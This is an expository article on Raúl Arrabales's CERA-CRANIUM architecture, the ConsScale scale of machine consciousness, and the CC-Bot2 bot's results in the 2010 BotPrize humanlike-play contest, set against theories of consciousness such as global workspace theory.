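# CERA-CRANIUM game bots and the ConsScale rating of machine consciousness

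## Machine consciousness research and the ideas behind Arrabales's work

CERA-CRANIUM is a software architecture for controlling robots and computer-game characters, and ConsScale is a scale for grading how conscious an artificial agent is. Raúl Arrabales Moreno, who usually publishes as Raúl Arrabales, developed both at Carlos III University of Madrid between about 2007 and 2011 with his doctoral supervisors, Agapito Ledezma and Araceli Sanchis. The work belongs to machine consciousness, a field in which researchers try to model or build consciousness in artificial systems. A game bot running on CERA-CRANIUM won a 2010 contest for humanlike play, but it rated level 2 on ConsScale, which runs from -1 to 11. How to interpret these results depends on which of the literature's several meanings of "consciousness" is used.

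### Kinds of consciousness

The philosopher Ned Block complained that people use the word "consciousness" for quite different things, and in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995) he separated two of them. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in a state, such as seeing the redness of a ripe tomato. Access consciousness is the availability of a content for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. For example, a driver who notices a red light can use that information to infer that the cross traffic is moving, to brake, and to tell a passenger why she stopped. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, points out that Block's definition requires the content to be "poised" for such uses, so it can be access conscious even when nobody is using it.

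Engineers often use a third, looser notion called functional consciousness. It covers the cognitive functions that accompany consciousness, such as attention, planning and learning, without any claim about experience. The computer scientist Stan Franklin used the term this way for agents like his program IDA, which found new postings for US Navy sailors. *Evaluation and Development of Consciousness in Artificial Cognitive Systems*, Arrabales Moreno's thesis (2011), treats "access" and "functional" consciousness as the same thing. The two can differ, though, because a program might plan and learn well even if its modules don't share information.

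Ordinary science can study access and function, but it is less obvious that it can study experience. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) distinguished what are now usually called the easy problems and the hard problem. The easy problems are to explain how a system tells stimuli apart, directs its attention or reports its own states, and they can be solved by describing the mechanism, however long it takes to find. The hard problem is to explain why any of this processing comes with experience at all. Arrabales Moreno borrows an illustration from the psychologist Kevin O'Regan, in which a neurobiologist can trace the sight of something red to a red-green channel in the brain that shifts towards red, but still hasn't explained the sensation of red.

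Philosophers call such felt qualities qualia (singular: quale). Arrabales Moreno lists three properties that most writers attribute to them. First, nobody can convey a quale to someone who has not had it. Second, qualia are private, so two people who both say "I see red" may be having different experiences, and comparing their reports would never reveal the difference. Third, qualia have structure. Visual experiences resemble one another in ways that they do not resemble experiences of sound. Privacy makes consciousness hard to measure, because a measurement requires something that more than one observer can check.

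Evidence on whether experience and access can separate usually comes from brain damage. Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis discussed prosopagnosia, or face blindness, in the first paper on the scale, *Criteria for Consciousness in Artificial Intelligent Agents*. A patient looks at a close relative and feels no familiarity. Part of the brain still recognises the face, but this recognition doesn't reach consciousness. Arrabales and his colleagues interpreted this as both a loss of experience and a disorder of access.

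That double loss makes the case poor evidence about what experience is for. In *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, Block (1996) illustrated the problem with blindsight, in which patients guess correctly about things in a blind part of the visual field but cannot use the information to act. Their deficit doesn't show that experience is what allows information to guide action. They lack access to the stimuli as well as experience of them, so the missing access may explain the whole deficit, as it may for the unfamiliar relative. Block allowed that the concepts of access and experience may refer to a single thing in the brain, as "water" and "H2O" do in the world, but he objected to arguments that switch from one concept to the other unnoticed.

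### Global workspace theory and its computing relatives

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988, and it became one of the main sources for Arrabales's architecture. Baars wanted to explain matched pairs of processes in which one is conscious and the other is not. In *Neural hypotheses derived from Global Workspace Theory*, Baars (1997) gives the example of a skill that becomes automatic with practice.

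The theory applies, for example, to a guest at a noisy party who is deep in conversation when someone across the room says her name.

1. Many specialised processes run in her brain at the same time, all of them unconscious. Some separate voices, some keep her balance, and one happens to pick out her name.
2. Processes form temporary coalitions, and these compete for a place in working memory, the small store that holds what a person currently has in mind.
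3. Attention selects a winner. Its capacity is very limited, so only one coherent content gets through at a time. Attention is partly voluntary and partly automatic, and a person's own name can break in automatically.
4. The winning content becomes available to all the other processes. Memory can supply the owner of the voice, the motor system can turn her head, and she can say that somebody called her.

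On this theory, the guest is conscious of her name because that content has won the competition and gone out to the rest of the system. Baars (2005), in *Global workspace theory of consciousness*, pictures a theatre in which the spotlight of attention falls on one actor while an audience of unconscious specialists watches from the dark. Other specialists work behind the scenes, and Baars calls their influence "context". One of his examples is a passenger on a night flight who sees the cabin tilt as the plane comes in to land. She has no visual evidence of a tilt, but signals from her organs of balance, of which she is unaware, shape what she consciously sees. Arrabales later gave his architecture a counterpart to these contexts, using commands that favour some contents over others.

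The experimental support comes mostly from comparing brain activity with and without awareness. In work that Baars reviews, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues flashed words and immediately followed them with a scrambled image, which kept viewers from consciously seeing the words. The hidden words activated the brain's word-recognition areas and little else. When people consciously saw the same words, there was also widespread activity in parietal and prefrontal cortex, and by 2005 more than a dozen studies had replicated the finding. This is good evidence that conscious contents spread widely in the brain. It bears directly on access, but readers of the theory disagree about whether it bears on experience. Dehaene (2026), lecturing at the Collège de France, still holds that what people subjectively experience as consciousness *is* the global availability of information. Arrabales Moreno finds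 in Baars a plausible explanation of access consciousness, and perhaps of self-awareness, but has difficulty finding one for phenomenal states. He meant his own model of artificial qualia to help fill that gap.

Baars had taken the basic design from blackboard systems in computing, in which independent programs solve a problem together by reading and writing on a shared store of data. One example is Hearsay-II, a speech recogniser built at Carnegie-Mellon University in the 1970s. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, call its programs knowledge sources. Each consists of a condition, which specifies when it can contribute, and an action. One source may label a stretch of sound, another may propose a syllable, and a third may propose a word. Every proposal goes onto the blackboard as a hypothesis with a time span and a credibility rating, and can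 trigger further sources. If the sound leaves it unclear whether the speaker said "till" or "tell", and "rings" or "brings", the system can hold four candidate phrases around the name Bob and use knowledge of grammar and meaning to eliminate some. Because computing time is limited, a control mechanism runs the most promising steps first. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, Hearsay-II interpreted 90 percent of its test sentences correctly.

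A blackboard system therefore already has specialists, a shared memory and a limited focus, but it lacks the bottleneck of Baars's workspace, which admits one coalition at a time and broadcasts it to all the specialists. Hearsay-II's blackboard can hold rival hypotheses at the same time, and any program that can use them has access to them. A program based on Baars's theory needs the bottleneck too, because a shared memory alone would only make it a blackboard system.

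Pandemonium, a pattern-recognition scheme by the computing pioneer Oliver Selfridge, contributed the idea of competition. Boeree describes it as a crowd of tiny demons, each listening for something like its own name. A demon that thinks it hears the name starts to yell, louder the surer it is, and its yelling may set off others. In *Pandemonium*, Selfridge (1959) favors working in parallel because it is often the easier way to handle data and because nearly independent modules are easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact.

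The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew on the same picture for his multiple drafts model of 1991, in which coalitions of unconscious processes keep revising competing accounts of events until one prevails. Dennett denied that the contents of consciousness come together in any central place, which is hard to reconcile with Baars's stage. Arrabales drew on both models. This is less of a contradiction for an engineer than for a theorist, because a program can edit many drafts in parallel and still publish one.

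### The field in the 2000s

Machine consciousness was a small and young discipline when Arrabales entered it. Its specialists had begun to hold yearly international meetings in that decade, and the first journal devoted to the subject, the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, appeared in 2009. Following the researcher David Gamez, Arrabales divides the work into four kinds: building machines that behave as conscious beings do, machines with the cognitive capacities associated with consciousness, machines whose architecture might produce consciousness, and machines that actually have experiences. Success at one kind does not imply success at another. A bot that passes for human in a game is an example of the first kind, regardless of how it works internally.

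Researchers hoped to learn about people as well as to build better machines. They would turn a theory of human consciousness into a program, compare the program's performance with people's, and revise the theory. Franklin's IDA was the best-known attempt to do this with global workspace theory. It negotiated with sailors by e-mail, weighing navy regulations against their preferences and the cost of moving them. A workspace passed the content of each message to many small programs, which Franklin called codelets, so that any of them could respond. Baars credits IDA with human-level performance at the job, but cautions that such programs show only that a workspace architecture can do useful work, not that the brain has one.

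Measuring machine consciousness had received much less attention. According to Arrabales Moreno, surveys of the field did not usually count it among the main areas of research. Clinicians had scales for grading patients' consciousness, but these relied on physiological signs that a program does not have.

### The project and its working hypotheses

Arrabales and his supervisors presented their first paper on ConsScale at a workshop in Estoril, Portugal, on 12 May 2008, and a second at a Nokia workshop the same year. The bots followed in 2009 and 2010. Arrabales worked on them with Jorge Muñoz, a university colleague whose skill he describes as key to the contest win. A journal paper on the scale appeared in 2010, and Arrabales submitted his thesis in February 2011 after four years of work, including stays at Nokia's research centre in Helsinki and the University of Sussex. In the acknowledgements,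 he thanks his supervisors for occasionally reminding him to return from philosophy to engineering.

Arrabales's position on experience changed over time. The Estoril paper introduced the term "integrative consciousness" for whatever useful functions phenomenal consciousness serves in living things. Arrabales and colleagues gave the example of a social agent that recognises a known face and should then form a content that includes a feeling of familiarity or, leaving experience aside, a "familiarity flag". In the Nokia paper, *ConsScale*, however, Arrabales Moreno, Ledezma Espino and Sanchis de Miguel (2008) adopted what they called a purely functional approach and conceded that critics might find it reductionist and incomplete. By 2011 Arrabales again included experience among the things to study, and the thesis opens with six working hypotheses.

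1. Phenomenal consciousness is open to study in artificial systems. Researchers can examine a machine's specification of the contents of the experience it models or has.
2. Consciousness does something: it integrates the contents of the mind and helps an organism adapt. Arrabales Moreno rejects epiphenomenalism, the view that experience is a by-product of brain processes with no effects of its own, so that an animal without felt pain would behave exactly as it does now.
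3. Consciousness is a process, comparable to running software, and any physical system that can perform the right computation can produce it. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, by contrast, attribute it to quantum effects inside neurons, which a conscious machine would have to reproduce.
4. Conscious processing is the tip of an iceberg of unconscious activity. Artificial systems fall short mainly because of how their designers organise the processing, and faster computers alone will not fix that.
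5. Science can study consciousness by combining outside observation with a subject's reports. Here Arrabales Moreno follows Dennett, who treats a report as evidence of what people believe about their own experience. A machine's specifications of its contents can play the same part.
6. The level of consciousness of an artificial system can be measured. Cognitive abilities define a sequence of levels, against which researchers can compare different machines.

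Arrabales Moreno offered these as starting assumptions and did not expect to settle all of them. Some rest on functionalism, the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what causes it, how it affects other states and what behaviour it leads to. For a functionalist, pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that makes a creature wince, protect the wound and want relief. On this view the material makes no difference, so a machine with the right internal organisation would be in pain too.

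The software hypothesis is fully functionalist, since Arrabales Moreno extends it to a mind that experiences the world through qualia. The iceberg hypothesis is close to functionalism because it emphasises design over hardware, though an engineer could accept it as practical advice. The two hypotheses about method require weaker assumptions, since a researcher can inspect a machine's account of its "experience" without deciding whether it has any, as Arrabales Moreno says. The claim that consciousness has a function does not require functionalism either, because someone could believe that felt pain changes behaviour and also that only living tissue can feel it.

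That claim is also the hardest of the six to support. Arrabales Moreno reasons that evolution produced conscious experience and so must have selected it for its advantages. But a trait can evolve as a by-product of a useful one, and the Estoril paper had allowed that qualia might be a mere side effect of access. Broadcasting contents in a workspace would itself achieve integration, so crediting integration to experience invites Block's objection. The familiarity flag illustrates the difficulty. If a flag in a program does everything the feeling of familiarity does, the feeling has no separate function for evolution to favour, but if the flag does less, the program leaves out part of what needed explaining.

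Measurement depends on functionalism less visibly. Arrabales Moreno contrasts his approach with Φ ("phi"), a quantity from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's information integration theory that is meant to measure phenomenal consciousness directly. His own scale grades abilities that fall under the easy problems, because he thinks engineers should deal with those before attempting the hard problem. This is a sensible plan of work, and a list of abilities can rank machines by ability whatever the truth about experience. But treating the rank as a degree of phenomenal consciousness requires assuming either that being conscious consists in having these abilities, properly integrated, or at least that experience increases with them.

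## How the CERA-CRANIUM architecture works

Baars's theatre and Dennett's competing drafts are metaphors, so an engineer who wants to implement them on a robot has to decide what a "coalition" is in code, what it competes for and how the program picks a winner. Arrabales built CERA-CRANIUM so that researchers could try different answers. *CERA-CRANIUM* (Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis, 2009), a set of slides for a workshop in Hong Kong, presents it as a test bed with four variables: the model of consciousness, the agent that it controls, the agent's mission and its environment. To compare two models, a researcher keeps the other three variables fixed and rewrites only the top layer of the program.

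### Workspaces and layers

CRANIUM (Cognitive Robotics Architecture Neurologically Inspired Underlying Manager) runs many small programs at once and gives them shared memories called workspaces. CERA (Conscious and Emotional Reasoning Architecture) arranges the workspaces in layers and steers what happens in them.

A CRANIUM workspace is a blackboard much like Hearsay-II's. Each specialised processor subscribes to the kinds of data it can use. When such data appears, the processor does its one job and posts the result for the others to read. Every item and every processor has an activation level, a number that affects how much of the computer's time it gets. This level corresponds to the yelling of Selfridge's demons. The first version ran on Microsoft's Robotics Developer Studio, which could pass more than 10,000 messages a second between programs on a single computer.

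CERA has four layers:

- The sensory-motor services layer connects the program to a particular body. It reads the sensors and sends commands to the motors, so a game bot needs a different one from a robot.
- The physical layer contains the first workspace. It puts sensor readings and movements into a common format and checks that commands stay within safe limits.
- The mission layer contains the second workspace, where processors build contents that matter for the task, such as a map of a building or the fact that an enemy is attacking.
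- The core layer has no workspace. It holds the modules that decide what the lower layers should concentrate on, and in practice these have mostly been sets of rules.

Arrabales used two workspaces so that a programmer could replace all the body-specific parts without changing the mission-specific ones, or vice versa. He acknowledges that a single workspace could have handled all the percepts.

The program continually selects what the agent should consciously perceive next and what it should do next. Conventional controllers concentrate on the second choice. Arrabales and Muñoz argue that a machine must also make the first if it is to choose its actions as a person would, and they describe this as the main difference between their game bot and its rivals. Other controllers also ignore irrelevant input, but CERA-CRANIUM is unusual in selecting the content of conscious perception in a separate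 step, with a result that a researcher can inspect.

### From a collision to a movement

Suppose a robot mapping a building hits a corner with its front bumper. The sonar gave no warning because a corner can deflect ultrasound instead of sending it back. Of the five contact panels across the front, the middle one and its two neighbours, 19 degrees to either side, register pressure at almost the same moment.

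The sensory-motor services layer passes the three readings to the physical layer. There, a sensor preprocessor turns each one into a simple percept by labelling it with a place and a time. The place is a vector from the centre of the robot, so it gives a relative position such as "just ahead and slightly to the left". For a contact panel, the program calculates this vector from the panel's angle and height and the robot's radius. For a sonar echo, it uses the sensor's angle and the measured distance. Two more vectors mark the left and right edges of the stimulus, which gives the percept a width. The time comes from an internal clock that counts milliseconds. Arrabales calls the whole label a J-index. Because all percepts have one, the program can compare a touch with an echo or a patch of colour.

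The simple percepts go into the physical workspace, where every processor in that layer can read them. One processor, a percept aggregator, looks for percepts with similar labels. It finds three contacts that are side by side and nearly simultaneous, and merges them into one complex percept with a combined position and the average of their times. The complex percept goes back into the physical workspace and up to the mission workspace.

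Processors in the mission layer assemble walls and obstacles into corridors and rooms, and finally into a two-dimensional map, which is this robot's mission percept. The program may be working on several possible maps, but only one can be in the mission layer's focus at a time. The old map showed free space where the corner is. A processor that predicts sensory input therefore posts a "mismatch" percept, which starts with a high activation level because something unexpected may need attention.

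The map and the mismatch then reach the core layer, whose rules determine where the robot should direct its attention. Arrabales named the exploring robot's rules after emotions. "Curiosity" directs the focus towards a content and "fear" directs it away. In one of his examples, something new appears on the map at 22.5 degrees to the robot, and curiosity selects that direction. The core layer sends its choice to both workspaces as a context command, which has the same kind of label as a percept.

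Action runs in the opposite direction. Processors propose behaviours, each labelled with the position where it would leave the robot. Those that would end nearest the commanded position are the most likely to be selected. An action planner breaks the selected behaviour into steps, which for this robot are stopping, driving forward and turning, and the physical layer queues them for the motors. The movement changes what the sensors detect, and the cycle begins again.

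### Activation and reflexes

The context command works by changing activation levels. When a workspace receives one, it recalculates the activation of each percept in inverse proportion to the distance between the percept's label and the command's:

activation ∝ 1 / distance (context, percept)

If a command refers to the part of the visual field between 8 and 14 degrees, a percept at 15 degrees gains more activation than one at 60 degrees. A processor's activation depends on the percepts it could work on. The program stops processing percepts with very low activation, which saves computing time, and keeps working on the most active ones until one wins. The distance can also include properties besides place and time, such as colour. Each extra property makes the calculation more arbitrary, because a programmer has to decide how many metres should count the same as one second, or how many degrees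 the same as a shade of red.

Behaviours compete in a similar way. *The awakening of conscious bots* (2010), the Conscious-Robots contest team's account of its game bot, gives the example of a bot that can shoot left or right. If an enemy is on the left, the active context points left and the bot will most likely shoot that way. The program discards the other action or keeps it in the queue until it is too old to be useful.

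A robot that hits a wall can react without waiting for a new map. As soon as the complex percept of the collision appears, a reactive processor in the physical layer can post a simple behaviour such as backing away, and a planner turns it into motor commands without involving the upper layers. Arrabales distinguishes this reflex loop from a second loop through the mission layer, in which the robot performs a task "unconsciously", and a third through the core layer, in which it performs a task "consciously". Here, "conscious" means only that the information has passed through the core layer. All three loops can run at the same time.

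Reflexes normally have the highest priority, but the core layer can override them. If the only way into an unexplored area is to scrape past a wall, processors in the physical layer favour keeping clear of the wall, while those in the mission layer favour going in. The core layer's more general goal is to keep the robot's assessment of its own performance as high as possible. Collisions lower this assessment and progress with the map raises it, so whether a scrape is worthwhile can depend on how the robot has done so far. An observer infers all these goals from how the processors interact, since none of them exists as an item in the program.

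### The exploration test

Arrabales tested the attention mechanism on a simulated Pioneer 3-DX, a wheeled research robot, in a simulated building. He removed the noise from the distance sensors and gave the robot its exact position because he wanted to study attention, not how a robot works out where it is. He compared three versions of the program by how much new floor area each discovered.

The first version of the robot had only the physical layer's reflexes. One processor detected the nearest object, another detected possible impacts, and the core layer sent no context commands. This robot discovered an average of 0.19 square metres per second.

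The second version discovered 0.29 square metres per second, about 53 percent more than the first. It added a processor that found the direction with the most free space, and a goal of heading that way. The context for this goal was active only when the robot was in no danger of hitting anything. The physical layer took over near an obstacle.

The third version explored 0.36 square metres per second, about 24 percent more than the second. Another new processor calculated the direction of the largest unexplored area, and a context favoured going that way whenever the robot was in an area it had already explored. The robot could still get trapped in a room for a while, discovering almost nothing, because it could not plan a route through the building.

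The comparison holds the robot and its task constant, so the improvement comes from what Arrabales added. But at each step he added a detector, a goal and a context together. A robot that can detect unexplored floor and has the goal of reaching it should explore faster under almost any reasonable controller. Measuring what the context mechanism contributes would require another version with the same detectors and goals but a fixed order of priority: avoid obstacles first, then head for unexplored areas, then for free space. If that version also reached 0.36, the workspace machinery would have added nothing to the speed.

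The test better supports Arrabales's more modest conclusion that contexts are an efficient way to combine several strategies in one robot. The robot ignored information about unexplored areas while it manoeuvred around an obstacle, then used it again afterwards. This shows that the switching works, but not that other methods of switching would do worse.

### Following another robot

In a second task, one simulated Pioneer had to follow another at a constant distance. The program had to combine two senses because the camera could show the target's direction but not its distance. The program divided each camera image into 64 segments and made a simple percept from each. Arrabales greatly simplified recognition by defining another robot as a red object that moves, so the active context favoured percepts that were red and in motion.

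In his worked example, two neighbouring segments contain enough red to form one complex percept. Its direction matches that of the sonar sensor mounted at 10 degrees, which reads 2,493 millimetres. The aggregator joins the percept with the reading, giving the robot a target with both a direction and a distance. When the sensors disagreed, a bumper contact outweighed a sonar reading that suggested open space.

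The robot followed a target that a person steered by hand, provided that the target didn't try to escape. Arrabales says he wanted to show that the same labels could combine information from different senses, not to achieve robust pursuit. The simple task was enough to show that the labels could do this, but it is much weaker evidence that the program could pick out a target among several moving red things.

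### The consciousness model and the parts that existed

Both robots ran parts of a larger design that Arrabales called MC3, the "Model of Cognition in CERA-CRANIUM". It draws on the functions that Baars attributes to consciousness and on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's account of emotion. MC3 has ten mechanisms, and the thesis describes how each would work in the physical, mission and core layers. The table below compares the design with what Arrabales had implemented.

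| Mechanism | How it should work | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The core layer sends context commands that change activation in both workspaces | Working in the robots, with hand-written rules |
| Self-assessment | Each layer rates progress towards its goals, and the core layer combines the ratings | Simple scores and "emotions" in the exploring robot |
| Global search | Processors can reach any content in their workspace | Fully available |
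| Preconscious management | Winning contents move up a layer, and only these reach explicit processing | Available in outline, but dependent on a complete core layer |
| Contextualisation | Shared properties such as place and time group contents together | Fully available |
| Prediction | Processors compare what they expect with what the sensors report and post mismatches | A basic version in the exploring robot |
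| Memory | The workspaces hold current contents | Working memory only, with nothing long-term |
| Learning | Various methods could operate in any layer | Not implemented |
| Self-coordination | The core layer plans, sets priorities and makes decisions | No general mechanism; each agent had its own rules |
| Communication of mental states | The agent specifies its explicit contents to an observer | A viewer program that displays what reaches the core layer |

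Arrabales describes only two mechanisms as fully available, and both are basic properties of a blackboard with labelled entries. Most of the gaps are in abilities that people would associate with a mind, such as learning and remembering the past. For all three layers, the thesis's entry on learning is that various mechanisms can operate there. The viewer became important later, when Arrabales used the contents that reach the core layer as his "artificial qualia".

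MC3 has ten mechanisms and no component called "consciousness". Arrabales hypothesizes that access consciousness emerges when the mechanisms interact, and that they may also be the basis for experience. No robot had all ten, so the experiments could not test this hypothesis. They did show that a few of the mechanisms could run together and control a machine.

### How far it is a global workspace

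*A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) restates Baars's theory as requiring modules, shared processing and a broadcast back to the modules. CERA-CRANIUM clearly has the first two, but it is less clear whether it has the broadcast.

Any content that a processor posts in a CRANIUM workspace is immediately available to all the other processors there, whereas in Baars's theory content must first win a competition. According to *A Case for AI Consciousness*, a representation is conscious when it is in the global workspace. Arrabales, however, treats the contents of both his workspaces as unconscious by default, and counts only the winners selected for explicit processing as conscious in the functional sense. If a CRANIUM workspace were a global workspace, even the reading from a single contact panel would be conscious.

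The broadcast may happen after the core layer has received the winner, but the core layer sends down only a context command, which specifies a place, a time or some other property and not the content itself. Processors in the physical layer receive only the region to favour, without the map or the conclusion that an enemy is attacking. If the brain of the guest at Baars's noisy party worked like this, her memory would receive not her name but an instruction to favour whatever came from the left.

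The command changes the activation of percepts, processors and behaviours in both workspaces, which fits Baars's view that conscious contents recruit unconscious processes. A winning content therefore has a global influence, but to be globally available, it must also be something each specialist can use for its own purpose. Arrabales could have come closer to Baars's theory by having the core layer post each winner back into both workspaces and adding processors that could use it there.

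Having two workspaces also weakens the theory's single focus. Each workspace has its own focus, which passes a selection to the layer above, so there are two bottlenecks in series. Neither workspace reaches the whole system, and processors in the physical layer do not share the mission workspace. The result resembles a hierarchy of filters more than a theatre with one stage. A single sequence of contents appears at the top, but descriptions of the design differ on how narrow it is. In the general architecture, the core layer receives a set of percepts from the mission layer's focus, while in the bots it receives only the winning percept.

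CERA's core layer comes close to being a central executive. Arrabales and colleagues draw it as a rule-based system with general goals, and it explicitly decides what the agent should do next. Its control is incomplete, since reflexes can act without it and a behaviour from the core still has to compete with others. Even so, this is awkward for a design that also claims descent from Dennett's model, which has no centre. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024) describes the Conscious Turing Machine, a later mathematical model in the same tradition as CERA, which differs from global workspace theory by formally defining the competition for broadcast and by deliberately having no central executive.

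People also wrote most of the system's knowledge by hand. They chose the processors, the properties used to calculate distance and the rules that turn an "emotion" into a command. In the game bot, Conscious-Robots registered each processor in the program code and planned to replace this with a configuration file or a graphical tool. It described the bot as a partial implementation of the model. Global workspace theory doesn't require specialist processors to learn their jobs, so hand-written ones are consistent with it. But they make it hard to tell whether the architecture or the rules are responsible when an agent behaves well, because a good rule for avoiding walls would also work in a simpler program.

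How much these departures matter depends on how one interprets the theory. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) applies philosopher Jonathan Birch's distinction between a cautious and an ambitious interpretation. On the cautious interpretation, a global broadcast network is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adult humans, which implies nothing about robots. On the ambitious one, competing modules and a capacity for global broadcast could count as evidence of consciousness in other systems. CERA-CRANIUM has competition but at best a weak form of broadcast. Adding the missing step would bring it closer to the ambitious criteria, but these are very easy to meet. The paper notes that two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace would satisfy the theory's functional criteria.

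## CC-Bot2 and the 2010 contest for humanlike bots

The robot experiments used simple tasks because harder ones would have needed better sensing and more hardware. Arrabales avoided these limits by using computer games, where a bot (a game character controlled by a program) gets clean data about its surroundings. This lets a researcher concentrate on what the bot should attend to and do next. Human opponents in the game can also judge whether they are playing against a person.

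Arrabales chose Unreal Tournament 2004, a first-person shooting game. In its "deathmatch" mode, players roam a virtual world, collect weapons and all fight one another. They normally score one point for each kill, and anyone who dies returns within seconds. Some researchers deny that software in such a world can have the kind of body that consciousness requires. Arrabales and his colleagues replied that a bot has sensors and can act, and that it affects the real world because human players respond to it.

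### From CC-Bot1 to CC-Bot2

CC-Bot1, the 2009 version, ran on the same Microsoft software as the robots and connected to the game through Pogamut, a programming library for bots. Pogamut was written in Java, so Arrabales used a translated version, and the mismatch caused technical problems. For CC-Bot2, in 2010, he and Muñoz moved the architecture to Java and used a newer version of Pogamut directly.

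Pogamut supplied much of the bot's perception. The exploring robot had to combine three contact readings before it could represent a collision, but Pogamut reports ready-made events, such as a player coming into view, along with their positions. CERA's lowest layer only had to check the bot's state at intervals and pass on significant changes. The program labelled readings of the bot's own condition, such as its health, separately from readings of the outside world. Because Pogamut supplied ready-made events, the part of the architecture that builds percepts had less to do in the game than on a robot, and good play is weak evidence of how well that part works.

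CC-Bot1 had five types of percept: an impact, damage to the bot, its own shooting, a weapon and an attacking enemy. CC-Bot2 dropped the impact percept and added 13 others, including an enemy approaching or running away, something unexpected happening, and "I am in trouble", for situations that could lead to death. The number of specialised processors rose from 6 to 20.

| Job | Processors in CC-Bot1 | Added in CC-Bot2 |
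|---|---|---|
| Detecting events | Attacks, enemies, obstacles | A second obstacle detector; players leaving view; arrival at a destination; being stuck; restarting after death |
| Moving and looking | Wandering at random, going to a point, avoiding obstacles | Jumping over obstacles; backing away after a collision; looking towards the focus of attention; looking while moving |
| Fighting | None listed, although the bot could shoot | Choosing a weapon; choosing a target; chasing; running away; keeping enemies at a distance |

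For example, these processors respond when another player opens fire on CC-Bot2 as it wanders through a level. The bot's health falls, and the attack detector posts a "being damaged" percept. A player is also in view and coming closer, which produces an "enemy approaching" percept. The enemy detector, which looks for damage together with a possible culprit, finds both and posts "enemy attacking" in the mission workspace. This is a guess, and a bot shot from behind might identify a harmless player in front of it as the attacker.

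"Enemy attacking" then competes with other accounts of the situation, such as "I am in trouble". If it wins, it goes up to the core layer, where rules compare it with the bot's goals. Progress towards a goal gets a positive value, and a setback, such as an attack, gets a negative one. The basic rules are to approach positive events, move away from negative ones, and turn to face neutral ones. The core layer also sends a context command pointing to the location of the attack.

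Meanwhile, another processor selects an enemy to shoot and posts a firing action. According to Conscious-Robots, two more processors respond to this action: one aims and shoots, while the other proposes movements to avoid enemy fire. These movements have priority over random wandering. The processors for running away can also propose a retreat, so the bot fights or flees depending on which behaviour has the highest activation. When several enemies attack at once, the active context helps keep the bot from constantly switching targets.

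The positive and negative values that Arrabales described as "emotional" are only labels that rules attach to events. Conscious-Robots listed learning, a memory of past episodes and a model of emotions among the features it still hoped to add.

### CC-Bot1's scores and the 2009 contest

Before the 2009 contest, Arrabales and his supervisors tested CC-Bot1 against three other bots in ten deathmatches, after two practice matches to let the learning bots train. A bot with hand-written rules averaged 19.2 kills and CC-Bot1 averaged 18.3. A bot that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which actions work best in each situation, averaged 5.2. A hybrid of Q-learning and expert rules averaged 11.3.

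CC-Bot1 clearly beat the learning bots, but they had little time to learn in two practice matches. The rule-based bot is a closer comparison because people had also written CC-Bot1's processors by hand, and the workspace architecture gave CC-Bot1 no advantage over it in kills. However, the team wanted an average player rather than the most kills, because it thought people would rarely mistake a very strong or very weak bot for a human. It also acknowledged that CC-Bot1 made poor decisions in many situations, and blamed this mostly on the lack of complex learning.

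The team regarded a Turing test as the best way to look for "conscious-like" behaviour. In the original test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Philip Hingston, a computer scientist at Edith Cowan University in Perth, Australia, adapted the idea to Unreal Tournament and launched the BotPrize in 2008. Hingston noted in *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (2010) that Turing proposed a test of intelligence, whereas the BotPrize tests a bot's ability to appear human.

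In the first two contests, a judge, a bot and another human played ten-minute matches, and the judge then rated both opponents on a five-point scale. A bot had to convince four out of five judges in 2008, and none did. The humans all received higher average ratings than the bots in both years. Judges and players said that bots were recognizable because they got stuck, forgot about opponents or shot very accurately, while humans were more aggressive and responded to the situation.

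CC-Bot1 was one of 15 entrants in 2009, by MIT Technology Review's count, but it failed to qualify for the final and so received no judges' ratings. Dicken, a judge that year, criticized the format in *A Turing Test for Bots* (2011). Each match contained exactly one bot, so judges had to work out which opponent it was rather than rate how humanlike each opponent seemed. Each judge also met each bot only once, alongside a different human every time, which left no baseline for comparing the ratings.

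### The judging game of 2010

Hingston redesigned the contest for 2010, mainly to make it easier to run. He put all the players in a match together and made judging part of the game. Every human was both a player and a judge, and the server recorded their verdicts as they played.

They gave these verdicts with a modified weapon, the Link Gun. A player uses its primary firing mode on an opponent they think is a bot and its alternate mode on one they think is human. A correct verdict kills the opponent and earns the shooter ten points, while an incorrect one kills the shooter and deducts ten points. The two modes look and sound the same, so onlookers cannot tell which verdict the shooter gave. The gun works only once on each opponent in a match, which prevents players from trying one mode and then the other.

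The contest consisted of three one-hour sessions, each with four 15-minute matches. All players had random names, and the organisers disabled or altered features such as chat that might reveal players' identities. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, of the University of Texas at Austin, had entered a bot called UT^2. They report in *Botprize 2010* that each session had five competing bots, six or seven human judges, and one or two of the bots that come with the game. The competing bots could also use the judging gun, but CC-Bot2 never did.

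A player's humanness rating is the share of the human judges' verdicts on it that were "human". Sources differ on what a bot had to do to pass. According to Arrabales, it had to fool a majority of the judges and score higher than the least humanlike judge. Arrabales and Muñoz say only that more than 50 percent of the judges' verdicts on the bot had to be "human". If no bot passed, the one with the highest rating won.

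### The results and how far chance could explain them

Eleven teams entered, and the results were announced at a conference in Copenhagen in August 2010. No bot passed, but CC-Bot2 had the highest rating of the five finalists. Arrabales also broke down the mistaken verdicts by judge, as percentages of all the verdicts each bot received. The counts below are those percentages converted back into whole votes. Schrum and his colleagues published the same totals for CC-Bot2 and UT^2.

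The last column gives a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated here by Wilson's method, which treats each vote as independent. The interval is the range of underlying ratings that fit the votes reasonably well.

| Bot | "Human" votes | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Bot2 | 14 of 44 | 31.82% | 20–47% |
| UT^2 | 9 of 33 | 27.27% | 15–44% |
| ICE-2010 | 7 of 30 | 23.33% | 12–41% |
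| Discordia | 8 of 45 | 17.78% | 9–31% |
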